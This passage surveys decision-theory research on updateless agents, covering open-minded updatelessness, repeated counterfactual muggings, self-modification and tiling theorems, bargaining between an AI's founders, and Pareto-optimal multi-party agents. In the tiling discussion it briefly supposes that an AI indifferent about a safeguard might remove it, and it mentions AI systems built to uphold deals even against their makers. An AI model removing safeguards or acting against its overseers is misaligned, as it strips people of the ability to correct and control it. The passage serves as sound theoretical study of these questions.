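A frozen prior is especially risky if the agent overlooked a possibility when it started. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have never thought of a possibility, as opposed to agents that assigned it the wrong probability. A "closed-minded" updateless agent that later thinks of the possibility sticks to its existing plan. An "open-minded" one works out what prior it should have started with had it known of the possibility, and switches to the policy that this revised prior favors, but it still doesn't update on its observations in the ordinary way.

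One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but can predict her policy perfectly and chooses the best response to it. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. She adopts a policy of always daring, which should make the opponent swerve.

The opponent dares anyway. It occurs to Alice for the first time that some opponents are "crazy" and dare no matter what. If she is closed-minded, she drives on, and crashes if the opponent is crazy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability, *p*, she should have given to such opponents at the start. Always daring would have been worth −10*p*, because she crashes only into crazy opponents. Swerving whenever the opponent dares would have been worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is more than 1/10. For example, if she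 thinks she should have considered the two kinds of opponent equally likely, always daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

Her open-mindedness weakens her commitment. A normal opponent can foresee that if it dares, she will think of crazy opponents and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe another version of the theory, in which an agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would let others exploit it in this way. That agent keeps daring, and does badly by the revised prior if crazy opponents are common. They show that no approach can always avoid exploitation and also always follow the best policy by the revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

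An open-minded agent may also want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily and so take the agent's commitments more seriously.

This approach doesn't directly settle what to do about a digit of pi. An agent that has already considered that the digit could be odd or even doesn't discover a new possibility by computing it, so it has no new reason to revise its prior. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set logical priors and whether to update on mathematical facts. But they think an agent might also revise its prior after finding better principles for choosing one, which could affect how much weight it gives to impossible worlds.

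### The same offer every week

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) considers letting an agent gradually take in facts it had set aside. In his main example, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay. If money is equally valuable throughout, UDT pays forever, because the policy of paying is as worthwhile in each later week as in the first.

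Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed, and to feel worse if Omega uses a digit of pi. But that feeling is a weak argument against paying, and some commenters were content to continue. One pointed out that the repeated offer resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

His better argument is about learning. A thought experiment usually gives the agent a prior that fits the problem exactly, but a real agent has to start with a broad prior and learn which world it is in. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. Even after years on Earth, a UDT agent will refuse Omega if the lizards' reward is large enough, just as it would if its prior had made No-mega likely enough.

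One commenter objected that any agent can have a bad prior. For example, an ordinary Bayesian might never eat apples because it expects a god to reward this after death. Demski answered that an updating agent can at least lower the probability of such a god as evidence comes in, while UDT decides using only the original probability.

He suggests a possible requirement called Eventual Learning. On day *t*, the agent uses UDT with its beliefs from an earlier day, *f*(*t*), as its prior. *f* can grow slowly but must grow without limit, so every fact eventually becomes part of the prior. This resembles his earlier proposal for policy selection, except that here the prior comes to include older facts as time passes.

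Suppose *f*(*t*) is the square root of *t*, and the agent learns the result of the toss on day 50, when Omega makes its first weekly request. The agent pays until day 2,500, when its prior first includes the result, and then stops. By then it has made 350 payments totalling $35,000. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $3.5 million. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent could go on paying, because its prior would never include the latest result.

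If the agent treated computed facts the same way, it would pay for a while after computing a digit of pi and later refuse. This would also roughly answer Dai's question about how much knowledge to set aside, since the agent would take long-known facts such as 1 + 1 = 2 for granted and ignore only recent discoveries. But the cutoff would depend on the choice of *f*, and the agent would lose part of what UDT was supposed to provide. By its original prior, every weekly offer is worth $4,950, so on day 1 it would want to bind itself to keep paying after day 2,500.

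Demski doesn't insist on Eventual Learning, but he denies that a reason based on the prior is always a good reason. In his example, people know exactly what they value and are building a UDT agent to pursue it, but they can't tell which of two priors expresses their view of the world. If the agent could find out, they would want it to use the right one rather than average the two forever. He thinks people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior to use. This is a good reason to correct a mistaken prior, but less clearly a reason to stop paying Omega over a coin that really was fair.

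He also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will make five offers and the agent has $500. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two worlds instead of its average wealth. This method is based on John Nash's solution to bargaining problems.

| Times the agent agrees | Wealth in the world that gains | Wealth in the world that pays | Product |
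|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. Its average wealth across the two worlds is $10,400, compared with $25,250 if it had paid all five times. A commenter objected that although the agent can respond differently to different offers, on any one offer it must still choose between using what it knows and keeping its commitment. Demski considered this compatible with his own view, since he was interested in repeated cases.

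He acknowledges that the bargain is hard to justify for the mugging alone, because the world that pays gets nothing in return, so it would have to be part of a larger deal between worlds. His *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes the proposal more definite. It divides the prior into hypotheses and maximizes the product of their gains, compared with what each would get if the agent simply updated. If "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate hypotheses, the first only loses $100 from a single mugging, so there is no deal and the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both possibilities and judges policies by their average result, it gains $4,950 when the agent pays. Whether the agent pays, as UDT requires, therefore depends on how its prior is divided.

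## When an updateless agent would rewrite itself

One test of a decision theory is whether an agent that follows it would replace its own decision procedure if it could do so for free. An agent that wants the replacement expects to make choices later that are bad by its own standards. In counterfactual mugging, the obvious replacement is a program that hands Omega the $100. The table shows how much each kind of agent would pay to get that program or to avoid it, assuming the usual payoffs and an Omega that predicts perfectly from a scan.

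| When the offer comes | Causal agent | Evidential agent | UDT1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Up to $4,950 to get it | Up to $4,950 to get it | Nothing |
| After the scan, before the coin toss | Up to $50 to avoid it | Up to $4,950 to get it | Nothing |
| After it sees heads | Up to $100 to avoid it | Up to $100 to avoid it | Nothing |

The $50 is the causal agent's expected loss from being replaced after the scan, when replacement brings only a 50% chance of losing $100. The UDT1 agent will pay Omega in every row, whether or not anyone replaces it.

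### What a causal agent would turn into

"Son of CDT" is a nickname for the program that a causal agent would write to replace itself. According to Soares and Fallenstein, if the agent rewrites itself at time *t*, the new program will always do what would have been best according to causal reasoning at *t*. It never redoes that reasoning from a later moment, which an ordinary causal agent would do.

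Suppose a causal agent rewrites itself on Monday. If Omega scans the new program on Tuesday and tosses the coin on Wednesday, the program pays. If Omega instead based its prediction on a Sunday scan of the original agent, the program refuses, because the rewrite could not affect that scan. It also refuses if the original agent already knew on Monday that the coin had landed heads, even if the scan comes later. The new program is therefore updateless only about what it learns after Monday.

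Arbital's *Son of CDT* notes that in Newcomb's problem, the successor takes both boxes if Omega examined only the original agent, even if Omega worked out from that examination which successor the agent would write. Unlike UDT1, the successor has a cutoff, and any program it writes keeps the same one. A program written on Friday will still respond to Tuesday's scan and ignore Sunday's, so later rewriting doesn't remove the flaw.

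Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, has discussed the general case, "son of X", which is whatever an agent following theory X would turn itself into. He finds such agents unsatisfying to study because one must work out what X would write before learning what son of X would do, and son of X is probably harder to understand than X. He also thinks that if there were a good reason to favor son of X, people would have a name for it that didn't mention X.

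He also argues that when an agent gains computing power over time, "son of X" and logical updatelessness are nearly equivalent. The early agent chooses a program for its later self to run. That program can carry out long calculations and act on the answers, but the early agent chooses it without knowing those answers. For example, if a causal agent can't yet compute a certain digit of pi and expects Omega to scan its successor tomorrow, it will write a successor that pays even after computing the digit, just as a logically updateless agent would.

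Dai agreed that this was the obvious next step for UDT and noted that it resembled UDT2. It has the same problem of deciding how long the early agent should think. He added that if several groups are building AIs, each has an incentive to give its AI less thinking time than would otherwise be best, so that its AI commits before the others do.

Another participant questioned the need to understand "son of X", the agent that X would replace itself with, arguing that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its choice of replacement, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. But an agent can decide well in most matters and still choose its successor badly. For example, a causal agent facing a blackmailer who has its old code might pay to keep the weakness that the blackmailer exploits.

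### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, studies when an agent's best successor is the agent itself. It treats an agent as a series of agent-moments, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if the earlier moments of an agent with those properties trust the later ones, so that the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor. Whether a set of properties tiles depends on which modifications are available.

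Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on tiling in 2013, using agents that act only on what they can prove. Suppose such an agent wants to activate a successor with the same axioms, and each performs an act only after proving it safe. To approve the successor in general, the agent must prove, for every act, that if the successor can prove the act safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this about an act only if it can already prove the act safe. An agent that could prove this about every act could therefore prove every act safe, including the dangerous ones.

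The difficulty applies to an agent's current program as well as to new ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering a change to its code can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation may be able to prove less than the one before. The same paper mentions two constructions that limit this loss. Each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

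*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions that cause the trouble. The agent's reasoning must be able to refer to itself, and it must satisfy three conditions:

- If the agent can prove A and can prove that A implies B, it can prove B.
- If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.
- It can prove every theorem of the logic.

Many standard logics of knowledge and belief include these conditions along with others that make the logics inconsistent when statements can refer to themselves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

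*Understanding Trust* takes another approach. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any agent tiles. Demski and his co-authors offer what they call mathematical sketches of tiling proofs for agents that maximize expected utility.

### What the tiling theorems show

Their theorem for UDT1.1, mentioned earlier, assumes only that payoffs depend on outward behavior. For example, a robot that would have resoldered its circuits can instead pretend to do so and then act exactly as the resoldered robot would have.

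The second theorem, for UDT1, also has to rule out coordination problems like the one with the buttons. It assumes that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act that policy prescribes must also look at least as good when the agent considers that act alone. The paper describes this assumption as too convenient, because the agent ends up trusting itself without reasoning about how it makes decisions.

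Their third theorem, also for UDT1, replaces this with narrower assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A rewriting changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a rewriting. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response by rewriting is worth the same as only appearing to rewrite and giving that response anyway. |
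| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whatever my calculation picks as best" at least as highly as the best specific option. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it would choose for the other observation alone also belongs to the best pair of responses. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1's rule, though it needn't know which acts the rule will pick. |

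The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary act. Suppose an agent can take an action now that forces it to give response *b* to a later observation.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as a harmless imitation of the act now, together with *b* later.
2. That combination can't be worth more than the best available combination of an ordinary act now and a response later.
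3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can replace the specific later response with "whatever my calculation picks for the best combination" without lowering the value it expects.
4. By Action Coordination, that response is also the one UDT1 would pick if it considered the later observation alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will give this response. Supposing that it will do so therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary act now.

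So rewriting itself is worth no more to the agent than the best ordinary act. This result doesn't require the agent to know what its later self will do, which makes it more realistic than the theorem for UDT1.1.

The third step requires a strong assumption, as a simple example shows. Suppose that tomorrow a robot will press a green button worth $10 or a red one worth $5, and that today it can solder a wire that forces it to press green. If it values tomorrow's choice at $10, it gains nothing from the wire. But if it thinks it has a one-in-five chance of pressing red by mistake, it values the choice at 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $5 = $9 and would pay up to $1 for the wire. The theorem assumes that the agent has no such doubt about itself. Demski and his co-authors compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

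The limits on rewriting are also severe. The agent can't change many responses at once or start a chain of further changes, and every change must be certain to work. The authors expect that they can relax some of these limits, but not all of them for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself is good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

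Fairness restricts the agent's beliefs, because the theorems use expected utility under its prior. The prior might give a one-in-a-thousand chance that a being will pay $1 million to any agent that really rewrites itself, and nothing to one that pretends. If so, the agent would give up as much as $1,000 to rewrite itself, even if no such being exists.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems prove only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself. It may be indifferent. The UDT1 agent in the first table, for example, is indifferent about a free program that would act just as it does. This matters to someone who wants an AI to keep a safeguard, because an AI that is indifferent about removing it might still remove it.

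### Wyeth's objection

Bayesian theories of rationality require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth accepts this as a powerful standard but argues that UDT takes it so far that it interferes with learning. Any agent may do badly if it starts with a poor prior, but agents with reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. A UDT agent may keep acting on its original prior despite that evidence, so it can be consistent over time and still be wrong throughout.

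Wyeth asks how far back the agent's imagined commitments should go. If they go back to before the agent existed, they rest on almost no knowledge of the universe. If they go back only to its creation, when it might already know some basic facts, it is unclear why the agent doesn't commit itself then. He answers that no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so UDT is a theory for agents with limited computing power.

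He objects most strongly to applying the same idea to mathematics, because a single early mathematical mistake could leave an agent with a bad strategy permanently. He attributes this extension to Dai. The extension fits UDT2 if the agent commits early, and it fits the logical priors from the MIRI workshop, but it doesn't fit UDT1, whose mathematical intuition module keeps learning.

Wyeth's alternative is son of EDT, in which an evidential agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for situations it foresees, then rewrites itself to follow that policy. On this account, an agent adopts updatelessness when it has a particular reason to.

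A case from Soares and Fallenstein shows the value of foresight to an evidential agent. An AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher will send a message demanding $100 million, and explaining the whole setup, only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the message takes paying as a sign that there is no scandal. It pays because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

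Judged from before the message, a policy of paying has an expected cost of

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million,

while a policy of refusing costs 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An evidential agent that foresees the scheme would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to become one that refuses. If the message takes it by surprise, it hands over the $100 million. UDT1 refuses in both cases.

Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask an agent to succeed in the situations it foresaw. He admits that his proposal inherits some of UDT's problems. A new agent might rewrite itself immediately, while it still knows almost nothing, and a long series of changes might produce a policy that nobody can understand. He hopes the agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and could use what it had learned by then. He thinks letting a new agent modify itself is unsafe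 under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

A defender of UDT can reply that an updateless agent does learn. Its policy can include acting on new evidence, as in Dai's urn, and it ignores evidence only when its prior gives it a reason to. But Wyeth's complaint is about the prior, and this reply relies on the prior to determine which reasons are good.

Demski had already conceded much of this in 2024. In his essay about Omega's weekly offers, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an imaginary critic argues that an agent that updates will want to modify itself to be more updateless. Demski replied that nobody had yet proved that a UDT agent wouldn't want to modify itself too. He expected an agent with a broad prior to do so "out of ignorance", because it would take too many nonsensical possibilities seriously. The 2025 theorems don't contradict him, because they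 exclude by assumption beliefs such as the one about a being that rewards rewriting.

The critic also argues that an agent must regard its own beliefs as the most useful ones to have. Demski replies that this holds only compared with beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs, or her own later ones, will be more accurate than her present beliefs even if she doesn't know what they are. The critic answers that she can treat the later beliefs as an observation and plan how to respond to them. But then her present mind has to represent every set of beliefs she might come to hold, and it may not have room for them all. So a limited agent may have reason to let its later self change the prior, which strict updatelessness forbids.

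### The same offer with a digit of pi

The claim that a UDT agent has no need to rewrite itself applies when the agent judges all its choices by one fixed prior and faces the kind of problems the theorems cover. A UDT1 agent stops meeting the first condition once it expects to compute something it is unsure of. The theorem for UDT1 uses the same probabilities for the agent's present choice and for the later choice it expects to make. If the agent's mathematical intuition module will compute a digit of pi in between, the agent can foresee that its later choice will rest on different probabilities.

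Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. A UDT1 agent that can't yet compute the digit would pay up to $4,950 for the program that pays Omega, the same as the causal agent in the first table. Once it finds that the digit is odd, it would pay up to $100 to avoid the program.

Keeping the early probabilities would remove the agent's incentive to rewrite itself but expose it to Wyeth's objection. *Understanding Trust* calls the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Its authors would like such an agent to act on its later knowledge unless it has good reason not to, and they illustrate this with a biased coin.

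In one example, Omega tosses a coin, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. The agent initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and Omega lets it watch some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten practice heads and no tails, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead averages over what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. UDT1.1 gives the right answer in both versions without rewriting itself, because its prior covers all the possible tosses.

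Extending this to mathematics requires a similar list of everything the agent might come to believe by thinking. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of the statements they apply to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such lengthy statements that would let the agent treat its own changes of mind as observations. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that these rules, with further conditions, would lead to a tiling theorem for UDT1 under mathematical uncertainty, but they haven't proved one.

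Garrabrant later suggested improving the theorems in a different way, by letting the instances of a UDT agent communicate with one another. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recalls thinking early on that some proof along these lines should work, but not seriously trying to develop it for some time.

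## Two founders negotiating one AI's goals

Two people who build an AI together are in much the same position as an agent writing its own successor, except that they want different things. Dai described such a pair in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* to bring his puzzle about paperclips and staples closer to real life. The founders have to settle the AI's goals before they know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of them. Much of this follows from the AI's design, but they can't work it out in advance. Dai considers three things they might do:

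- **Fix weights now.** The AI maximizes a weighted average of their two utility functions.
- **Bargain later.** They program in the two utility functions separately, and the AI chooses the weights by a formal bargaining rule once it knows more.
- **Feign ignorance.** They follow the staple maximizer's reasoning and negotiate as if they knew even less than they do.

He didn't say which was right, though he expected any weights chosen now to look wrong once the facts were in.

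### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Ruth and Sam's AI will control one unit of resources. The AI will turn out to be good at serving one founder's goals and bad at serving the other's, and each founder is equally likely to be the one it serves well. The whole unit is worth 10 to that founder or 1 to the other, and half the unit is worth half as much. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

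With equal weights, the AI gives everything to the lucky founder, because 10 is more than 1. Each founder expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and one of them ends up with nothing.

If they bargain later, they might use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950 and Demski adapted for bargains between possible worlds. This solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If the lucky founder's share is *s*, the product is 10*s* × (1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is ½.

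| Arrangement | Lucky founder gets | Unlucky founder gets | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Nash bargain, struck later | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The founders can also compromise between the two. If they agree now that the unlucky one will get a share *f*, each expects ½ × [10(1 − *f*) + *f*] = 5 − 4.5*f*. Guaranteeing the unlucky founder a tenth of the resources lowers each founder's expected value by only 0.45 and ensures that both get something.

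If the figures are true utilities, they already reflect how the founders feel about risk, so the risk of getting nothing isn't a separate argument against equal weights. It may be a reason to doubt that the founders value resources linearly. Suppose each founder's utility is instead the square root of the figure above. Equal weights then give the lucky founder 10/11 of the resources and the other 1/11. Each founder's expected utility is about 1.66, compared with 1.47 from bargaining later, so the early deal is still better, but by much less than with linear utilities.

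### Harsanyi's theorem

An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. An even split is Pareto optimal once the founders know who is lucky, but planning to split evenly before they know is not, because another plan gives each founder an expected 5 instead of 2.75.

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi explains the difference. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it for an agent acting on behalf of several parties. If the parties share a prior, a Pareto optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with Ruth's expected utility on one axis and Sam's on the other. The agent can also choose between policies at random, so the points fill a shape without dents. At any point on the shape's upper edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it,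 and the line's slope gives the weights.

The later bargain breaks this rule because its weights depend on who is lucky. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum will split the resources only if it weights the unlucky founder's utility ten times as heavily as the lucky one's. The Nash solution produces these weights because it doesn't depend on the scale of each founder's utility, and so doesn't account for how much more the resources could do for the lucky founder.

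An advantage of ignoring scale is that the founders don't have to agree on how to compare their utilities, as they must for equal weights to mean anything. If Sam multiplied all his figures by 11 and the AI believed him, equal weights would give him everything even when Ruth was lucky, but the Nash bargain would stay the same. Sam could still manipulate the Nash bargain by exaggerating what he could get without Ruth. If she is lucky and the AI believes that he could get 0.6 on his own, the AI maximizes 10*s* × (1 − *s* − 0.6), and Sam's share rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

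Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights the founders should choose. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. So the founders can know that fixed weights are best and still disagree about what the weights should be, much as players can disagree about which of several equilibria to aim for.

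### Pretending to know less

If the founders have no idea who will be lucky, pretending not to know changes nothing. But suppose early tests show that Ruth has a 95% chance of being the lucky one. Equal weights would give her an expected 9.5 and Sam only 0.5. If they bargain later, Sam expects 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.725, so he would rather wait. In this example, he prefers equal weights to waiting only if his chance of being lucky is more than 1 in 11.

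Ruth could reply, as the staple maximizer does, that Sam would have accepted equal weights before the tests, so he should accept them now. Like the paperclip maximizer, Sam will probably get nothing from a deal he never made, but he has only a veto, whereas the paperclip maximizer controls everything.

They could instead strike a Nash bargain now, over whole policies and using the real odds. The AI would then give Sam everything if he was lucky, and about 24% of the resources if Ruth was. Compared with waiting, Sam's expectation stays at 0.725, while Ruth's rises from 4.775 to 7.25. This seems a sensible plan for founders who have already seen the tests, and they don't have to decide how much of their knowledge to ignore.

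They would still have done better to negotiate before the tests. If the tests were equally likely to favor either founder, agreeing to equal weights beforehand would have given each an expected 5. Bargaining after the results would have given each an expected (7.25 + 0.725) / 2, or only about 4. This calculation doesn't settle Dai's original question, which is whether Sam should honor a bet he would have accepted before the tests.

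### When the founders disagree

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties share a prior. Critch and his co-authors study what happens when they don't, using an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

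If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. In effect, they have bet on the color. The robot can't produce this result by looking at the cake and then maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever the color. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time.

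Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must at every step choose the act that maximizes

*w*₁ × P₁ × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability the first party's prior assigned to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility that party would now expect from the act. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second party. The machine therefore gives more and more weight to whichever party predicted its observations better.

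Suppose the starting weights are equal and the robot sees red. Without the common factor of ½, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob had given red the same probability, the ratio of their weights would not have changed, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

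The calculation resembles Bayesian updating, but it changes whose wishes the machine serves. Critch suggests that an agent built this way might feel as if it were discovering which values were correct. He adds that this connection between facts and values is a fiction produced by the mathematics of the compromise.

Desai, Critch and Russell tested such an agent in FrozenLake, a simulated grid world, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. In a world without slipping, the agent set off toward goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second party's beliefs gave such a run a probability of about 17%,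 so its weight relative to the first party's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In a world with slipping, the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

### How far this answers Dai

These results support making the deal early. A Pareto optimal machine evaluates its whole policy using the beliefs the parties held when they built it. In that respect it is updateless, and it keeps settling their bets after one of them starts to lose. If Ruth and Sam have the same beliefs about who will be lucky, their weights stay fixed under the theorem. If each is 90% sure of being the lucky one and they start with equal weights, the machine still gives everything to whoever is lucky, and each now expects 9.

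But the theorem covers only empirical uncertainty, not logical uncertainty, so it assumes that two founders who fully understood the AI's design would agree about what follows from it. One could still treat the AI's measured efficiency as an observation and apply the formula, which seems reasonable if the founders' probabilities for that efficiency are consistent. The theorem would still take their priors as given, so it doesn't determine how much knowledge they should set aside.

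Critch lists other limits of the theorem. It doesn't account for what each party could get by walking away, and it assumes that both know each other's beliefs, which they may have reason to misreport. It also assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, which fails if somebody can copy or simulate the machine. He warns that without a better theory of such cases, the parties might unknowingly give their machine a policy that leaves it open to extortion in problems like Newcomb's. UDT was meant to deal with these problems, so the theorem can't replace it.

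### Who would reopen the deal?

Unlike the paperclip maximizer, the founders can make their deal while they are still ignorant and leave the AI to carry it out. If nobody can alter the AI later, it doesn't matter whether the unlucky founder regrets the deal.

If the founders can still alter the AI, their deal is in danger. Under equal weights, the unlucky founder gets nothing but would get 0.5 from a new bargain, so if that founder can still switch the AI off, they have a reason to threaten to do so. Critch and Russell say the success of such contracts depends on whether the parties are willing to honor them after their bets have been settled. Desai and colleagues measured how the losing party's prospects changed by running 100 simulations, based on that party's beliefs, from each point along the agent's path. In the world without slipping, the losing party expected a good result until the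 agent turned away from goal 2, and then the party's expectations fell sharply. In the other world, the losing party knew after one move that it would get nothing.

In other deals, the winner wants to back out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both gain a great deal by agreeing to share. Once one side knows it will win, it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

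The early deal spreads resources out here, whereas for Ruth and Sam it concentrates them. In both cases, this is because the deal moves resources to where they are worth most, given the parties' initial probabilities. The gain from the deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. In Forethought's example, both sides prefer an even split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

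Forethought also describes a deal between two researchers, one whose work depends on an unproved conjecture being true and one whose work depends on its being false. They agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other, with a trusted friend as judge. The deal insures each of them against being wrong about the conjecture, but whoever was right would not agree to it after seeing a proof.

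Two updateless parties could in principle wait for the facts and still keep the bargain, but only if each had good evidence that the other would too and they agreed on which earlier state of ignorance to judge the bargain from. A signed agreement settles both matters, but the parties have to sign it before they have had much time to reflect. Forethought tentatively favors early deals with safeguards, and thinks that sharing between great powers would be the most valuable kind and the hardest to achieve. To enforce such deals, it suggests measures such as having the parties grow at matched rates, so that neither can win by a single betrayal, and building AI systems that would uphold the terms even against their makers' interests.

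### Keeping the parties separate

A commenter on Dai's post thought that conflicting values within one person were a more down-to-earth example. Without mathematical uncertainty, the commenter wrote, a person's conflicting selves should merge into one agent with a weighted average of their utilities. Dai's problem suggests that it might be better to keep them separate until one knows more. Another commenter called keeping them separate the safe default, because one shouldn't discard information without understanding why it is irrelevant, unless it is too burdensome to keep.

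Keeping the selves separate can leave both sets of values worse off, however. Suppose someone cares about both music and medicine and doesn't know which they will be good at. With Ruth and Sam's figures, the expected utility under each set of values is 5 if the person decides now to pursue whichever goes well, and 2.75 if the two selves bargain over the person's time once they know which that is. The advice to keep the selves separate makes more sense when the person is unsure how much each value should count, or expects to understand the two values better later. A merger made now would lock in any mistake in the weights, and no bet between the two selves would make up for it.

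Some recent work also treats keeping the parties separate as valuable. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, and compares this to how the United States balances the rights of its member states. He draws on Garrabrant's argument that the result of a bargain need not obey the axioms behind expected utility theory. For example, those axioms don't allow an agent to prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes. Two founders with one indivisible prize might well prefer a toss to giving the prize to either of them outright, because a toss is fair.

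Such a coalition needs some form of updatelessness. Once the coin has landed in Ruth's favor, giving her the prize no longer leaves anyone else a chance at it. If the coalition then reconsidered what would be fairest, it would have the same reason to toss the coin as before, and it might never award the prize. To award it, the coalition has to accept the result because the toss was fair before the coin landed.

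## Chicken between two updateless agents

Ruth and Sam could negotiate before they built their AI. But two updateless agents may meet without any agreement, each having used its own prior to choose its policy. Suppose they are the drivers in a game of chicken with the following payoffs, the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
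| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the first driver thinks the second will go straight with probability *p*, swerving is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p* and going straight is worth 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*. Going straight is better if *p* is less than 1/2, so each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which each goes straight half the time. In the third, they crash a quarter of the time and average 2 each.

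### Settling one's policy first

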